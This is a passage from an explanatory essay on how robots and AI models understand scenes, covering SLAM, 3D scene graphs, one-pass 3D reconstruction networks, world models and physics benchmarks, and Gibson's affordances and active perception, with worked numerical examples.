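Two cameras give distances from wherever the robot is now. To combine measurements from different positions, the robot must know how it has moved, but to work that out it needs landmarks whose positions it already knows. Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) estimates both together. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, explains that the result gives the robot's planning and control software a consistent frame of reference in places it has never seen before. A typical system that uses cameras works like this:

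1. It picks out distinctive points in an image, such as the corner of a picture frame, and finds the same points in the next image.
2. It calculates which movement of the camera would best explain how the known points have shifted.
3. It adds new landmarks by finding where the rays from different camera positions cross.
4. It compares the current view with older ones to recognise places it has visited before, which is called loop closure.
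5. It adjusts the whole map and the robot's estimated path so that they fit all the measurements.

Without the last two steps, small errors would accumulate. A robot that misjudges its heading by 1 degree will be about 35 centimetres off course after 20 metres. When it returns to the door it started from, the map may show that door twice. Loop closure identifies the two as the same door, and the adjustment spreads the correction along the whole path.

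The quantity that the adjustment minimises is the total squared reprojection error:

E = Σ ‖uᵢⱼ − π(Tᵢ, Pⱼ)‖²

Here Tᵢ is the camera's estimated position and direction for image i, and Pⱼ is the estimated position of landmark j. The function π uses the pinhole formula to calculate where the landmark should appear in the image, and uᵢⱼ is where the program found it. The sum covers every sighting of every landmark.

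For example, a landmark 1 metre to the side and 5 metres ahead should appear 700 × 1/5 = 140 pixels from the centre. If the program found it at 143, the error is 3 pixels and this sighting adds 3² = 9 to E. The program could remove the error by moving the landmark about 2 centimetres sideways or 10 centimetres nearer, or by moving the camera 2 centimetres the other way. It can't tell which is right from a single sighting, but it usually can from hundreds of landmarks seen from many positions. This calculation gets large, so many systems use a simpler one based on a graph. *Semantic Mapping in Indoor Embodied AI* (2025) describes the graph's nodes as the robot's positions and its links as measured constraints between them.

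### Attaching names to geometry

A map made of landmarks doesn't record objects such as chairs or rooms such as kitchens. One way to add them is to divide the space into small cubes and record which labels apply to each cube. Hughes and colleagues calculate that this takes too much memory. With L possible labels, a volume V and cubes of side δ, the memory needed is proportional to L × V/δ³, so halving the side of the cubes multiplies the memory by eight. One floor of an office building with 40 labels takes about 450 megabytes. A city 10 kilometres square would need 10 billion cells at a resolution of 10 centimetres, even if the map ignored height.

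Their solution is a 3D scene graph, a layered map. All the cubes that make up a chair link to one node labelled "chair", which links to a node for the room, which links to a node for the building, so the map no longer has to store every label for every cube. The group's system, Hydra, builds this graph while the robot moves. Its lowest layer is a mesh of the visible surfaces. Above that are objects and a network of "places", patches of free space the robot can travel through. Hydra groups the places into rooms. The first version, described in *Hydra* (2022), could find a room but not tell whether it was a kitchen or a bedroom. The 2023 version works this out from the objects inside. When the robot recognises somewhere it has been before, Hydra corrects all the layers together, so that a counter and the mug on it shift by the same amount.

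Maps of other environments need different layers. The survey *3D Scene Graphs* (Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues, 2026) describes city maps made up of districts, roads, intersections and lanes, which would suit driverless cars.

Hydra needs a fixed list of object categories, but *ConceptGraphs* (Gu, Kuwajerwala and colleagues, 2023) removed that restriction. The system first outlines everything in each image without naming it. CLIP turns each outlined region into a vector, and a depth camera gives the region's position in 3D. To decide whether it has seen the object before, the system adds two scores between 0 and 1: the share of the region's points that lie within 2.5 centimetres of a known object, and the similarity of the two vectors. If the total is over 1.1, the system merges the region with that object. Two identical mugs standing side by side might get 0.1 for position and 0.95 for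 appearance, a total of 1.05, so they would stay separate.

After that, a VLM captions each object from its ten best views. A language model combines the captions and describes relations such as "on" and "in". People who checked the results for seven indoor scenes judged 71% of the captions and 88% of the relations correct. The VLM, a 2023 model called LLaVA, caused most of the caption errors, so a current model would probably do better.

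### Fetching a mug

Suppose someone asks a robot in the hall for a mug. The planning software turns the scene graph into text, with entries such as "blue mug, 10 × 10 × 10 cm, centre at (3.2, 1.4, 0.95), on the counter, in the kitchen". A language model selects this entry, and a route-finding program searches the free space for the shortest path from the hall to the kitchen. When the robot arrives, it checks with its camera that the mug is there and uses the stored position and size to estimate roughly where to reach.

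For a large building, the text would be too long for the language model to read at once. SayPlan, a system in the survey by Rotondi and colleagues, searches the graph's layers step by step to make a plan. It then turns the plan into a route using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths.

The map can still help if the mug has gone. In one of Gu and colleagues' experiments, a wheeled robot went to fetch a shirt with a NASA logo, but the shirt was not where the map showed it. A language model read the list of other objects and suggested the laundry bag. Reading the map as text also helped the model with requests such as "something to drink other than soda". It chose a suitable object for all ten requests of this sort in a laboratory, whereas choosing the object whose CLIP vector was most similar to the request never worked.

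A map can also store facts that images don't show. Rotondi and colleagues imagine a metal bottle that somebody filled with water earlier. It looks the same as an empty one, so a robot that relies only on the current image cannot tell how heavy it is. If the map records that the bottle is full, the robot can grip it harder and avoid tilting it. The survey makes this point about vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn images and an instruction directly into movements and usually have no such record.

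### Predicting the geometry in one pass

Classical mapping is a chain of separate steps. Each step adds some error to the next, and later steps do not help earlier ones. The process often fails when there are few photographs, when objects are shiny, or when the camera hardly moves. In *DUSt3R*, Wang, Leroy and colleagues (2023) used these weaknesses as the starting point for a different approach.

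DUSt3R replaces most of the chain with one neural network. It takes two photographs from unknown cameras and predicts a 3D position for every pixel in both, using the first camera as the origin. During training, the program divides each set of points, predicted and true, by its average distance from the origin, then penalises the network for the distance between each predicted point and the true one. The division removes absolute size, so DUSt3R can predict the shape of a room without determining how large it is. The network learned regularities like the pinhole formula from examples rather than having them programmed in as rules.

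DUSt3R handles only two images at a time, so larger sets need a separate procedure to align the results. *VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removed that step. Its 1.2-billion-parameter network takes from one to hundreds of images and predicts all the camera positions, depths and 3D points in a single pass, often in less than a second. Some layers compare patches within one image, and others compare patches across all the images.

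VGGT's main successor is VGGT-Ω, from May 2026. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained it on more than 15 times as many labelled scenes as VGGT, including many with moving people and vehicles. They compared it with earlier systems on sets of ten images. In the table below, MegaSaM fits its results to each video by repeated adjustment, while the other systems predict in one pass.

| System | Camera score, still scenes (ETH3D) | Camera score, moving scenes (Sintel) | Depths within a factor of 1.25 (Sintel) |
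|---|---|---|---|
| MegaSaM | 5.9 | 22.5 | 74.1% |
| VGGT | 18.8 | 15.0 | 79.2% |
| Depth Anything 3 | 46.1 | 16.2 | 86.1% |
| VGGT-Ω (10 billion parameters) | 56.3 | 40.0 | 93.5% |

The camera score is strict. It counts only estimates of the cameras' relative position and direction that are less than 3 degrees out, and gives more credit to closer ones. If every estimate were 1.5 degrees out, the score would be 50. The depth measure is much more lenient. For a wall 4 metres away, any estimate from 3.2 to 5 metres counts as correct. On three collections of still scenes, VGGT-Ω's average depth error was between 0.7% and 5%, or about 1.5 to 10 centimetres at 2 metres. That is accurate enough for finding the kitchen, but an error of 10 centimetres is too large for picking up a mug by its handle.

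Classical adjustment is still more precise when conditions are good. The same paper notes that it can reduce errors in camera angle to a few hundredths of a degree, and recommends starting it from a network's prediction. Davison similarly wrote, in his part of the white paper *Visual General Intelligence* (Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2026), that the best methods for finding a camera's position and mapping landmarks were still mostly hand-designed. Systems that build dense or labelled maps, he wrote, mix designed and learned parts.

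Long videos are harder for these networks. VGGT-Ω divides a 512 × 336 pixel image into 672 patches, so a thousand images have 672,000 patches. A layer that compares every patch with every other makes about 450 billion comparisons. VGGT-Ω took 240 seconds to process a thousand images on one data-centre chip. A version that exchanges information between images only through a few summary vectors took 11.7 seconds, but its accuracy fell to about that of the original VGGT. *BlazeVGGT* (2026) describes a way to make VGGT 13 times faster on 2,000 images without retraining it.

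Another solution is to put the network inside a SLAM system. *VGGT-SLAM 2.0* (Maggio and Carlone, 2026) splits a video into short sections that each share one image with the next, and runs VGGT on each. VGGT reconstructs each section at its own arbitrary scale. If the first section puts a chair 2 units from the camera in the shared image and the second puts it at 3, the system multiplies the second section's distances by 2/3. It uses the median ratio over many points, so a few bad points have little effect.

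Loop closure then works much as before, with an added check for false matches. In an office with rows of similar cubicles, a standard image-matching program matched one cubicle to another with high confidence, which would have folded the map onto itself. Maggio and Carlone found that attention between corresponding spots in VGGT's 22nd layer is strong only when two images really overlap, and they used this to reject the false match. The system ran in real time on a wheeled robot and had about 23% less error in camera position and direction than its predecessor on a standard test. It still cannot determine the true scale. Some other networks, such as MapAnything, do predict metric scale, according to *VG3R* (2026).

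This work has begun to merge with the other views. *VG3R* builds its reconstruction on a model trained to generate video, and World Labs' Atlas, a world model, also reconstructs scenes. *VGGT-∀* (2026) extends one-pass reconstruction to identifying what someone could do with the parts of a scene.

### People, glass and rooms that change

Critics of explicit maps say that real places change too much, and are too complex, to map in this way. Moving people cause errors because SLAM calculates the camera's motion on the assumption that landmarks stay still. If a person fills much of the view and walks to the left, the program may wrongly calculate that the camera has moved to the right. Engineers usually deal with this by ignoring points whose motion doesn't match the majority, or by masking out people and cars. Newer networks rely less on such fixes. When the VGGT-Ω researchers grouped the network's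 internal vectors by similarity, one group followed a dancer and left out the crowd behind her, although nobody had labelled anything as moving.

Glass breaks DUSt3R's more basic assumption that each pixel corresponds to one 3D point. A pixel that shows a window could belong to the pane, the garden behind it or a reflection of the room. The network also produces a confidence score for each pixel, which a robot could use to treat such areas with caution. Extra physical measurements can help with shiny surfaces. 雷峰网's *从三维视觉到世界模型*, a report on the 2026 European Conference on Computer Vision, describes a system called Poppy that uses the polarisation of reflected light to work out which way a surface is facing. Neither method lets a robot determine for certain whether there is a glass door in front of it.

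Rooms also change while the robot is elsewhere, and a robot that relies on an old map may do worse than one that simply looks. The usual reply is that the robot should check the map when it arrives and correct it, as the robot looking for the shirt did. Some systems also learn which kinds of object tend to move, since a sofa's recorded position may stay accurate for months and a mug's for only an hour. But Rotondi and colleagues report that most systems keep a single estimate of the world and do not record how uncertain it is. Most planning experiments with scene graphs still assume a static room that the robot has seen completely, and most take place in simulation. Correcting the map on arrival makes sense as a design, but there is little evidence yet from robots that have operated in the same house for months.

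It is also hard to know in advance what to store. A robot may later need to know which switch controls which lamp, but a graph with every knob, handle and relation would be too large to maintain. Rotondi and colleagues suggest storing a compact learned description of each thing and working out the details when a task needs them. For an object that moves constantly, the map could replace its node with a note about where in the room it tends to be. Both ideas make the map less explicit and more like the vectors inside a VLM.

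Wang and Leroy's complaint about chains of steps also applies to naming objects. A mistake in outlining an object leads to a bad caption, which leads to a wrong relation and then a wrong plan. ConceptGraphs' own figures allow a rough estimate of how these errors add up. The statement "the mug is on the counter" needs two correct labels and one correct relation. If errors are independent, the chance that all three are correct is 0.71 × 0.71 × 0.88, or about 44%. Better VLMs will raise this figure, and seeing an object from several sides already helps. People who favour explicit maps can add that mistakes in a map are easy to find and fix. Someone can open the map, see that the mug is labelled "bowl" and change it, which nobody can do with a few numbers in a network.

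### Does the map have to be explicit?

Some evidence suggests that storing a map outside the model helps general VLMs. According to 雷峰网, VLMs taking a test called WalkerBench must find their way through city streets using only what they see as they go. They managed short stretches but got lost on longer routes. The developers then added a framework called Spatial-IDE, which records each place visited, its coordinates and the direction of travel in a graph. The average score of nine VLM agents rose by 105%. The framework also separates route planning from judgements about the current view, so the map may not account for the whole gain. A graph of street corners is also much simpler than a metric model of a kitchen.

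Other results suggest that geometric training can help without an explicit map. VGGT-Ω feeds its network's summary vectors into a VLA without converting them into a map. On simulated robot tasks, the VLA's success rate rose from 97.1% to 98.5%, which removed about half of the failures.

In 2018 Davison asked why a neural network should use up capacity learning 3D geometry, which people already understand well. VGGT and its successors have since learned a great deal of it with little built in, and VGGT-Ω kept improving as its training data grew from about 2,000 scenes to 2 million, as supporters of the first view would expect. But Davison also thought in 2018 that whether a system's parts were learned or designed might matter little to its overall structure, and in the 2026 white paper he writes that this is not the most important question. He expects both routes to lead to similar systems,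 and cares more about whether they can store information efficiently, update it and share it with people and other devices. A general model that retained the mug's location for a week, and could be corrected about it, might satisfy him even if no engineer could find a map inside it.

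## Third view: a machine needs to predict how the world changes

A map can show that a mug stands at the edge of a counter, but not that it will fall if somebody's sleeve catches it. Researchers who hold the third view think that understanding a scene largely means being able to predict what will happen in it. Someone who understands Souza's photograph expects the reading on the scale to rise and Nicholson to look puzzled. On this view, a machine must learn to predict such things by watching the world, because labels and text leave out most of what it needs.

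The best-known supporters are Yann LeCun, who left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, and Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet and later founded World Labs. Both want to build world models, but they define the term differently. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), LeCun describes a world model as something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". Li defines it more broadly, as a model that learns "the statistical structure of space and time", including how a place would look from a new angle and how objects move when pushed.

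In a June 2026 essay, Li sorts world models by what they produce. Renderers produce pictures for people to look at, simulators produce the underlying state of a scene, and planners produce actions. She warns that a renderer can make a flawless aerial shot of a city whose streets become incoherent as soon as someone tries to move through them.

### How much a child sees

LeCun often supports the view with an estimate of how much data reaches a child's brain. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he assumes that the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second:

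16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens, at about 3 bytes each, receives 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text. A person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that much, but a small child takes in a similar number of bytes just by looking around. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will not produce human-level AI.

The usual reply is that visual data contains much less information per byte than text. Most of what the eyes send at one moment is nearly the same as what they sent a moment earlier, whereas people have already condensed what they write. *PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a basis for a rough estimate of the difference. It describes a system that compresses the changes in a four-second video into 256 symbols from a vocabulary of 25,000. Each symbol carries log₂ 25,000 ≈ 14.6 bits,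 so the clip needs about 470 bytes, or 117 bytes a second. At that rate, the child's 16,000 hours come to about 7 gigabytes, less than a ten-thousandth of the language model's text.

That figure is too low, because PhiZero loses fine detail, needs the first frame of every clip and relies on a pretrained video model to fill in how things look. The true amount could be almost anywhere between the two estimates, so LeCun's comparison can't settle much by itself. His supporters can also reply that redundancy is useful, because it lets a machine teach itself by predicting one part of a video from another.

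### Predicting pictures

One way to practise is to predict the pictures themselves. Many video generators learn to do this by removing noise. The training program takes a true value x₀ from the video, mixes it with a random value ε, and gives the network the mixture:

x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τε

The network learns to predict ε − x₀, the direction from the true value to the noise, by minimising the squared error. Suppose x₀ is 0.8, ε is −0.4 and τ is 0.25. The mixture is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5, and the correct prediction is −1.2. Subtracting τ times this prediction from the mixture recovers the true value, since 0.5 − 0.25 × (−1.2) = 0.8. To make a new video, the program starts with pure noise and removes it over many steps, guided by a first frame or a caption. Most generators work on a compressed version of the video, which must keep enough detail to redraw every frame.

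A generator fits LeCun's definition once it also takes actions as input. *K2V* (O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, 2026) cites Google DeepMind's Genie as an example, in which a user acts inside the video and the model generates what happens next. Genie 3, which the company announced in August 2025, generates 24 frames a second and keeps its worlds consistent for a few minutes. It maintains this consistency without an explicit 3D map, by generating each frame from the earlier frames and the user's actions.

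World Labs' *Atlas*, released in September 2026, gives geometry a larger role. The model takes text, images, video and 3D data, and ties each image to a position in space. A user specifies a camera position, and Atlas generates the view from there. In one demonstration, it generated an aerial view of a property from a single photograph taken on the ground. It showed the garden in the photograph correctly and made up the rest. With a second photograph, it also got the cottage right, and with a third, the main house.

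With so few photographs, such a model has to invent some of the scene, so a robot using it would need some indication of which parts of the view are guesses. Atlas's demonstrations also mostly involve moving a camera through a scene. That is a kind of action, and predicting its result requires a good grasp of layout, but it's a different skill from predicting what happens when somebody pushes the mug.

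### Predicting features instead

LeCun thinks predicting pictures wastes effort. In a video of a ball rolling across a lawn, nobody can predict how each blade of grass will move, but a model that predicts pictures has to draw every blade anyway. He proposes predicting a more abstract description of the video instead. The best-known example is Meta's V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained on more than a million hours of internet video.

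The training program cuts each clip into small blocks, 16 pixels square and two frames long, and hides some of them. An encoder E turns the visible blocks x into vectors. From these, a second network, the predictor P, predicts the vectors of the hidden blocks. The penalty is:

L = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

Δ tells the predictor which positions are hidden, and y is the complete clip. Ē is a copy of the encoder whose weights are a running average of E's recent weights. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers in the two vectors. If the predicted vector is (0.5, −0.2) and the target is (0.7, −0.1), the penalty is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

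If the encoder gave every block the same vector, the predictor would always be right, but the model would have learned nothing. The slow-moving copy helps to prevent this, as does the stop-gradient operation sg, which keeps training from adjusting the target to suit the prediction.

The possible benefit is that the encoder can learn which details to describe. Suppose a leaf is equally likely to blow left or right. A model that must give a single prediction for each pixel does best by drawing a blur between the two. A noise-removing generator avoids the blur by picking one side, but it still has to learn to draw the leaf there. V-JEPA 2 can lower its penalty by leaving the leaf's position out of its vectors and using them for the ball's path. But it may also leave out details a robot needs, such as the exact position of a mug's handle, and planning can't recover them.

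Assran and colleagues compared encoders on a test of recognising movements, such as pushing something from left to right. V-JEPA 2 scored 75.3%, and SigLIP 2, which learns mainly from captioned images, scored 49.9%. On ImageNet, SigLIP 2 led 88.0% to 84.6%. These results fit the claim that captions teach names better than motion, but SigLIP 2 also encodes each frame separately, which makes movement harder for it to recognise. InternVideo2, which learns from videos paired with text, scored 69.7% on the movement test, so training with text may hurt motion recognition less than the first comparison suggests.

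V-JEPA 2 also did well at predicting which of thousands of possible actions a cook would take one second later. Its five guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged across action types, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system.

### Planning with predictions

To control a robot, a model also has to predict the effects of the robot's own movements. Assran and colleagues froze V-JEPA 2's encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with records of how the arm moved. Nobody had labelled the tasks or marked which attempts succeeded. The new model, V-JEPA 2-AC, takes the current image, the arm's position and a proposed movement, and predicts the vectors of the next image.

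A person gives the robot a picture of the goal, such as the cup in the gripper. The planning program then works like this:

1. It draws up many random sequences of movements.
2. It uses the model to predict the vectors that would result from each sequence.
3. It scores each sequence by the distance between the predicted vectors and the vectors of the goal picture.
4. It keeps the best sequences, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats the process several times.
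5. The robot makes the first movement of the final plan, takes a new picture and starts again.

Suppose the program considers moving the gripper 0, 5, 10 or 15 centimetres forward, and predicts distances to the goal of 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. It keeps the middle two options and considers new movements around 7.5 centimetres. The program starts again after each actual movement because prediction errors build up, and a new picture removes some of them.

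The researchers tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model trained on over a million robot recordings and then on the same collection as V-JEPA 2-AC. Each figure below is the average over 20 trials, 10 in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
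| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

With 20 trials, a success rate of 65% is compatible with a true rate of about 40% to 85%, but most of the differences from Octo are too large to be luck. The arm placed cups more often than it grasped them, but for placing, the researchers had in effect divided the task into steps by supplying three goal pictures, the first of which showed the object already in the gripper. They also had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked well, because the model has to infer from the image which way the arm will move.

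One of the laboratories also tested a version of Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, adapted to the same robot data. Cosmos failed all its attempts to pick up and place an object, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of those with a cup and 50% of those with a box. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each movement. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds, even though it considered ten times as many candidates. Predicting features was therefore more practical on one graphics chip in 2025. The experiment can't show whether the features themselves were better, because a faster generator could also have considered more movements. Both systems planned only one movement ahead in this comparison, whereas a task like tidying a kitchen requires planning many.

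### Telling possible events from impossible ones

Psychologists test what babies know about objects by showing them events that break the rules of physics, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen, and timing how long they look. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea for machines. It tests four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and do not pass through each other.

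Each scene has four computer-generated videos. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. In two of the videos, the ball behaves as it should, bouncing off a brick in its way or rolling straight on when there is no brick. The other two swap the outcomes, so the ball passes through the brick or swerves when nothing is in its way. Because each outcome is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, a model can't succeed just by learning that swerving balls look strange. At some point in every video, something blocks the view or the camera turns away, so the model also has to keep track of what is no longer visible.

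The researchers ask a general model whether a video is possible. For a predictive model, they measure how wrong its predictions are and treat a large error as surprise. Guessing would score 50% on the main set of 1,012 videos. The human baseline is 96.4%, using a majority vote of three people for each video.

| System | Date | Main set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 55.6% |
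| V-JEPA 2 | 2025 | 57.5% |
| PhiZero | July 2026 | 56.3% |

Even the 2025 scores are generous, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. The general models they tested are now so old that their scores are little guide to Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. The results are a bigger problem for the third view, because V-JEPA 2 learned by prediction from over 60 times as many hours of video as LeCun's four-year-old has been awake, and it was still close to guessing. If predicting video is the way to learn physics, a shortage of video was not the main reason V-JEPA 2 did so poorly.

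The first V-JEPA had scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys, whose scenes were much plainer, but fell to 53.8% on the new test. Its performance with hidden objects apparently depended on simple shapes and backgrounds. V-JEPA 2 can also process only a short stretch of video at a time, so some of its errors may be failures of memory.

General models often have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Priors to Perception*, showed GPT-4o a video in which a ball missed a row of dominoes, and it reported that the dominoes fell. In another, the dominoes fell without being touched, and it explained how the ball had transferred its energy to them. GPT-4o judged both videos in a matched pair correctly only 31% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random yes-or-no answers. *InfiniteWorld* (October 2026) tests whether models can tell what happened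 in a simulated scene with altered physics, and they still tended to give the answer that would be right on Earth. A good predictor should be able to detect from the first bounce that gravity is weaker than usual.

### Predicting real experiments

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) presents another test, Physics-IQ, based on videos the team filmed of 66 experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. A model receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of those three seconds, and has to generate the next five seconds.

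The scoring program mainly compares where, when and how much the picture moves. If the real and generated movements each cover 100 pixels and share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. The researchers filmed every experiment twice from three angles. Because of chance variation, even two real takes overlapped by only 0.68 on average, so the researchers set 100% at the similarity between real takes. There is no human baseline, because nobody has asked people to draw the missing five seconds. The best model in January 2025, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5%.

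Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, checked the test and found unclear descriptions for 69 of the 198 videos and irrelevant movement in 59. They corrected these and changed the scoring, so scores on the two versions are not comparable. Scores on the corrected version rose quickly during 2026:

| System | Date | Physics-IQ Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-14B | June 2026 | 32.2 |
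| Grok Imagine Video | June 2026 | 34.8 |
| PhiZero | July 2026 | 41.2 |
| StrucPhysVideo | September 2026 | 45.5 |
| Seedance 2.5 | November 2026 | 48.1 |
| FLUX 3 [large] | November 2026 | 51.1 |
| K2V, using Wan2.2-14B | November 2026 | 55.0 |

Some of this rise may have little to do with physics. *Off-Manifold Refinement* (2026) points out that a system can score higher by generating several videos and choosing one. Choosing from eight raised FLUX 3's score from 51.1 to 54.7. Better descriptions can also raise a score without any change in the model's knowledge of physics. With the corrected videos, Sora 2 scored 15.7 using the original descriptions and 26.5 using better ones, partly because it stopped moving the camera.

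The top result counts against the claim that predicting video is the best way to learn how the world behaves. K2V relies on Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general vision-language model, for the physics. Gemini predicts how the scene should develop and writes instructions for an image editor, which draws a few key moments. Wan2.2 then fills in the frames between them. O'Mahony and colleagues did not retrain any of these models, yet Wan2.2's score rose from 32.2 to 55.0. Better physics may not explain the whole gain, because K2V also freezes the picture once Gemini judges that everything has come to rest, which prevents stray movement that would lower the score.

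In *PhysLoop*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model build each event in a physics simulator, then used Seedance 2.5 to make the result look real. With Claude Opus 5 as the language model, this raised Seedance's score from 48.1 to 53.8. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) treats language models and VLMs as implicit world models that have learned how things behave from descriptions and images, which is close to the first view. LeCun's supporters can reply that Gemini also trained on pictures and video, and that planning a few key moments is much coarser than predicting how a cup will slip in a gripper.

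### Does realistic video show physical knowledge?

People who answer yes argue that a model could hardly continue a video well without learning that objects fall and that juice colours water. Language models learned grammar by predicting words, and video models could learn physics the same way. Even in 2025, VideoPoet correctly predicted how paint would smear across glass, and the rise in scores since suggests generators are learning more than surface appearance.

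The opposing answer is that a generator can make convincing video by reproducing common patterns. When Motamed and colleagues gave Runway Gen 3 a scene of a burning match about to enter a glass of water, it added a candle and lit it, although each frame looked fine. Lumiere, another generator, turned a red pool table green, presumably because most pool tables are green.

The researchers also asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick out the generated video from pairs of real and generated ones. Its accuracy was lowest for the original Sora, at 55.6%, which made Sora's videos the most realistic by this measure. But Sora also had the lowest physics score, 10.0%. Across the eight systems, the researchers found no significant link between realism and physics scores. However, eight systems is a small sample, and Sora lost points for cutting to new camera angles, which is more a failure to follow instructions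 than a failure to model physics.

Newer experiments by Chen and colleagues also show that one video can look much more realistic than another without being more physically correct. Human judges gave plain simulator footage 3.94 for physics and 2.59 for realism, while Seedance 2.5 got 3.80 and 4.29. Realism alone is therefore poor evidence of physical knowledge. This does not mean that generators have none, since they now predict many real experiments better than they did a year ago.

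A more basic objection is that watching video does not reveal causes. In videos of people entering dark rooms, a hand moves to the wall and the light comes on, but the footage alone may not show whether the switch, the hand or the opening door was responsible. A child in the room could find out by pressing the switch again. After training on a million hours of video, V-JEPA 2 could predict missing parts of a video, but it could not predict the results of a robot's movements until Assran and colleagues also trained it on recordings of a robot moving.

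## Fourth view: understanding is learned by acting

Researchers who hold the fourth view think most understanding of scenes begins with experiments like the child's with the light switch. They argue that animals use vision mainly to guide their movements, so what matters in a scene depends on what the viewer can do there and what happens when they try. A system that only watches gets no feedback about which details matter, so it could learn to draw door handles perfectly without learning which to turn and which to pull.

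### What a place offers

The American psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal. *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on vision, begins with the ground. A surface can support an animal if it is horizontal, flat, large enough and rigid enough. The last two conditions depend on the animal, so the surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a dog. A supporting surface that is also knee-high offers a seat, although an adult's seat may be too high for a child. Similarly, a person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch one.

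A stone can be a missile, a paperweight or a hammer, so a single label leaves out most of its uses. Gibson thought that people who can see what to do with a stone don't need to classify it at all. He also claimed that people usually notice what an object affords before they notice its colour or shape, and that infants start this way.

More controversially, he thought the light reaching a moving viewer already contains enough information to perceive affordances directly. His best example is looming, the rapid growth of an object in the image just before a collision. By the pinhole formula, an object of width W at distance Z spans w = fW/Z pixels. If the viewer approaches at speed v, that width grows by fWv/Z² pixels a second. Dividing the width by its rate of growth gives:

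w ÷ (fWv/Z²) = Z/v

Dividing an object's size in the image by the rate at which it is growing gives the time left before contact. If a doorpost spans 100 pixels and is growing by 20 pixels a second, the viewer will reach it in 5 seconds at the present speed. The calculation doesn't require the post's actual size or distance, so it works equally well in a dolls' house. The scale of the scene is still ambiguous, but a moving viewer can decide when to stop without knowing it.

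### The active and the passive kitten

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment on whether animals have to move themselves to learn to use their eyes. They reared kittens in the dark and put them in a lit carousel in pairs for three hours a day. In each pair, one kitten could walk, and a mechanism transmitted its movements to the other, which could not walk but received equivalent visual stimulation.

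Held and Hein then tested both groups of kittens on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a floor just below one side and an apparent drop below the other. The passive kittens, unlike the active ones, showed no sign of telling the two sides apart. They concluded that self-produced movement is crucial for developing this kind of visual skill.

In 1970, Hein and his colleagues tested whether being carried had simply made the passive kittens reluctant to move. Each kitten saw through one eye while it walked and through the other while the apparatus carried it. On the cliff, the same kitten succeeded with the first eye and failed with the second, so a general reluctance to move does not explain the result.

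Other researchers had trouble replicating the original experiment, however. In 1988 Richard Walk and his colleagues studied kittens that could not walk. Kittens given something interesting to watch, such as toy cars racing round a track, learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one, whereas kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention did not. Held also found that adults wearing prisms that shifted their view corrected for the shift if they walked around, but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair. Some later researchers, however, found that people could adapt without moving. Together, the experiments suggest that acting helps a great deal with learning to see, partly by directing attention, but they don't establish that it is necessary.

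### Looking as an action

Ruzena Bajcsy brought a related idea into computer vision. In *Active Perception* (1988), she complained that most work on machine perception analysed data that a sensor had collected passively. "We do not just see, we look," she wrote. People refocus their eyes, move their heads and sometimes put on spectacles to get a better view.

*Revisiting Active Perception* (Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, 2016) defines an active perceiver as an agent that knows why it wants to sense something, then chooses what to sense and how, when and where to do it. A camera that sweeps a room in a fixed pattern doesn't qualify, because its movements don't depend on what it has found so far. A typical SLAM system doesn't qualify either, since it builds its map from whatever route the robot takes.

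Their example is a robot making a Greek salad in a cluttered kitchen. The knife it needs is hidden behind a bowl, so the robot has to change its viewpoint or move objects until it can see the knife.

A simpler case shows why no amount of computation on the first image would help. Suppose a camera faces a flat box 40 centimetres wide and 2 metres away, and there may be a mug 10 centimetres wide standing a metre behind the middle of the box. The image is the same whether or not the mug is there. If the camera slides to the right, the box shifts left in the image faster than the mug does, because the box is nearer. After 50 centimetres the edge of the mug starts to appear, and after 70 centimetres the whole mug is in view. If nothing has appeared by then, that spot is empty. Active perception still depends on geometry, because the robot needs a rough idea of where the box is to choose a movement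 of 70 centimetres over one of 20.

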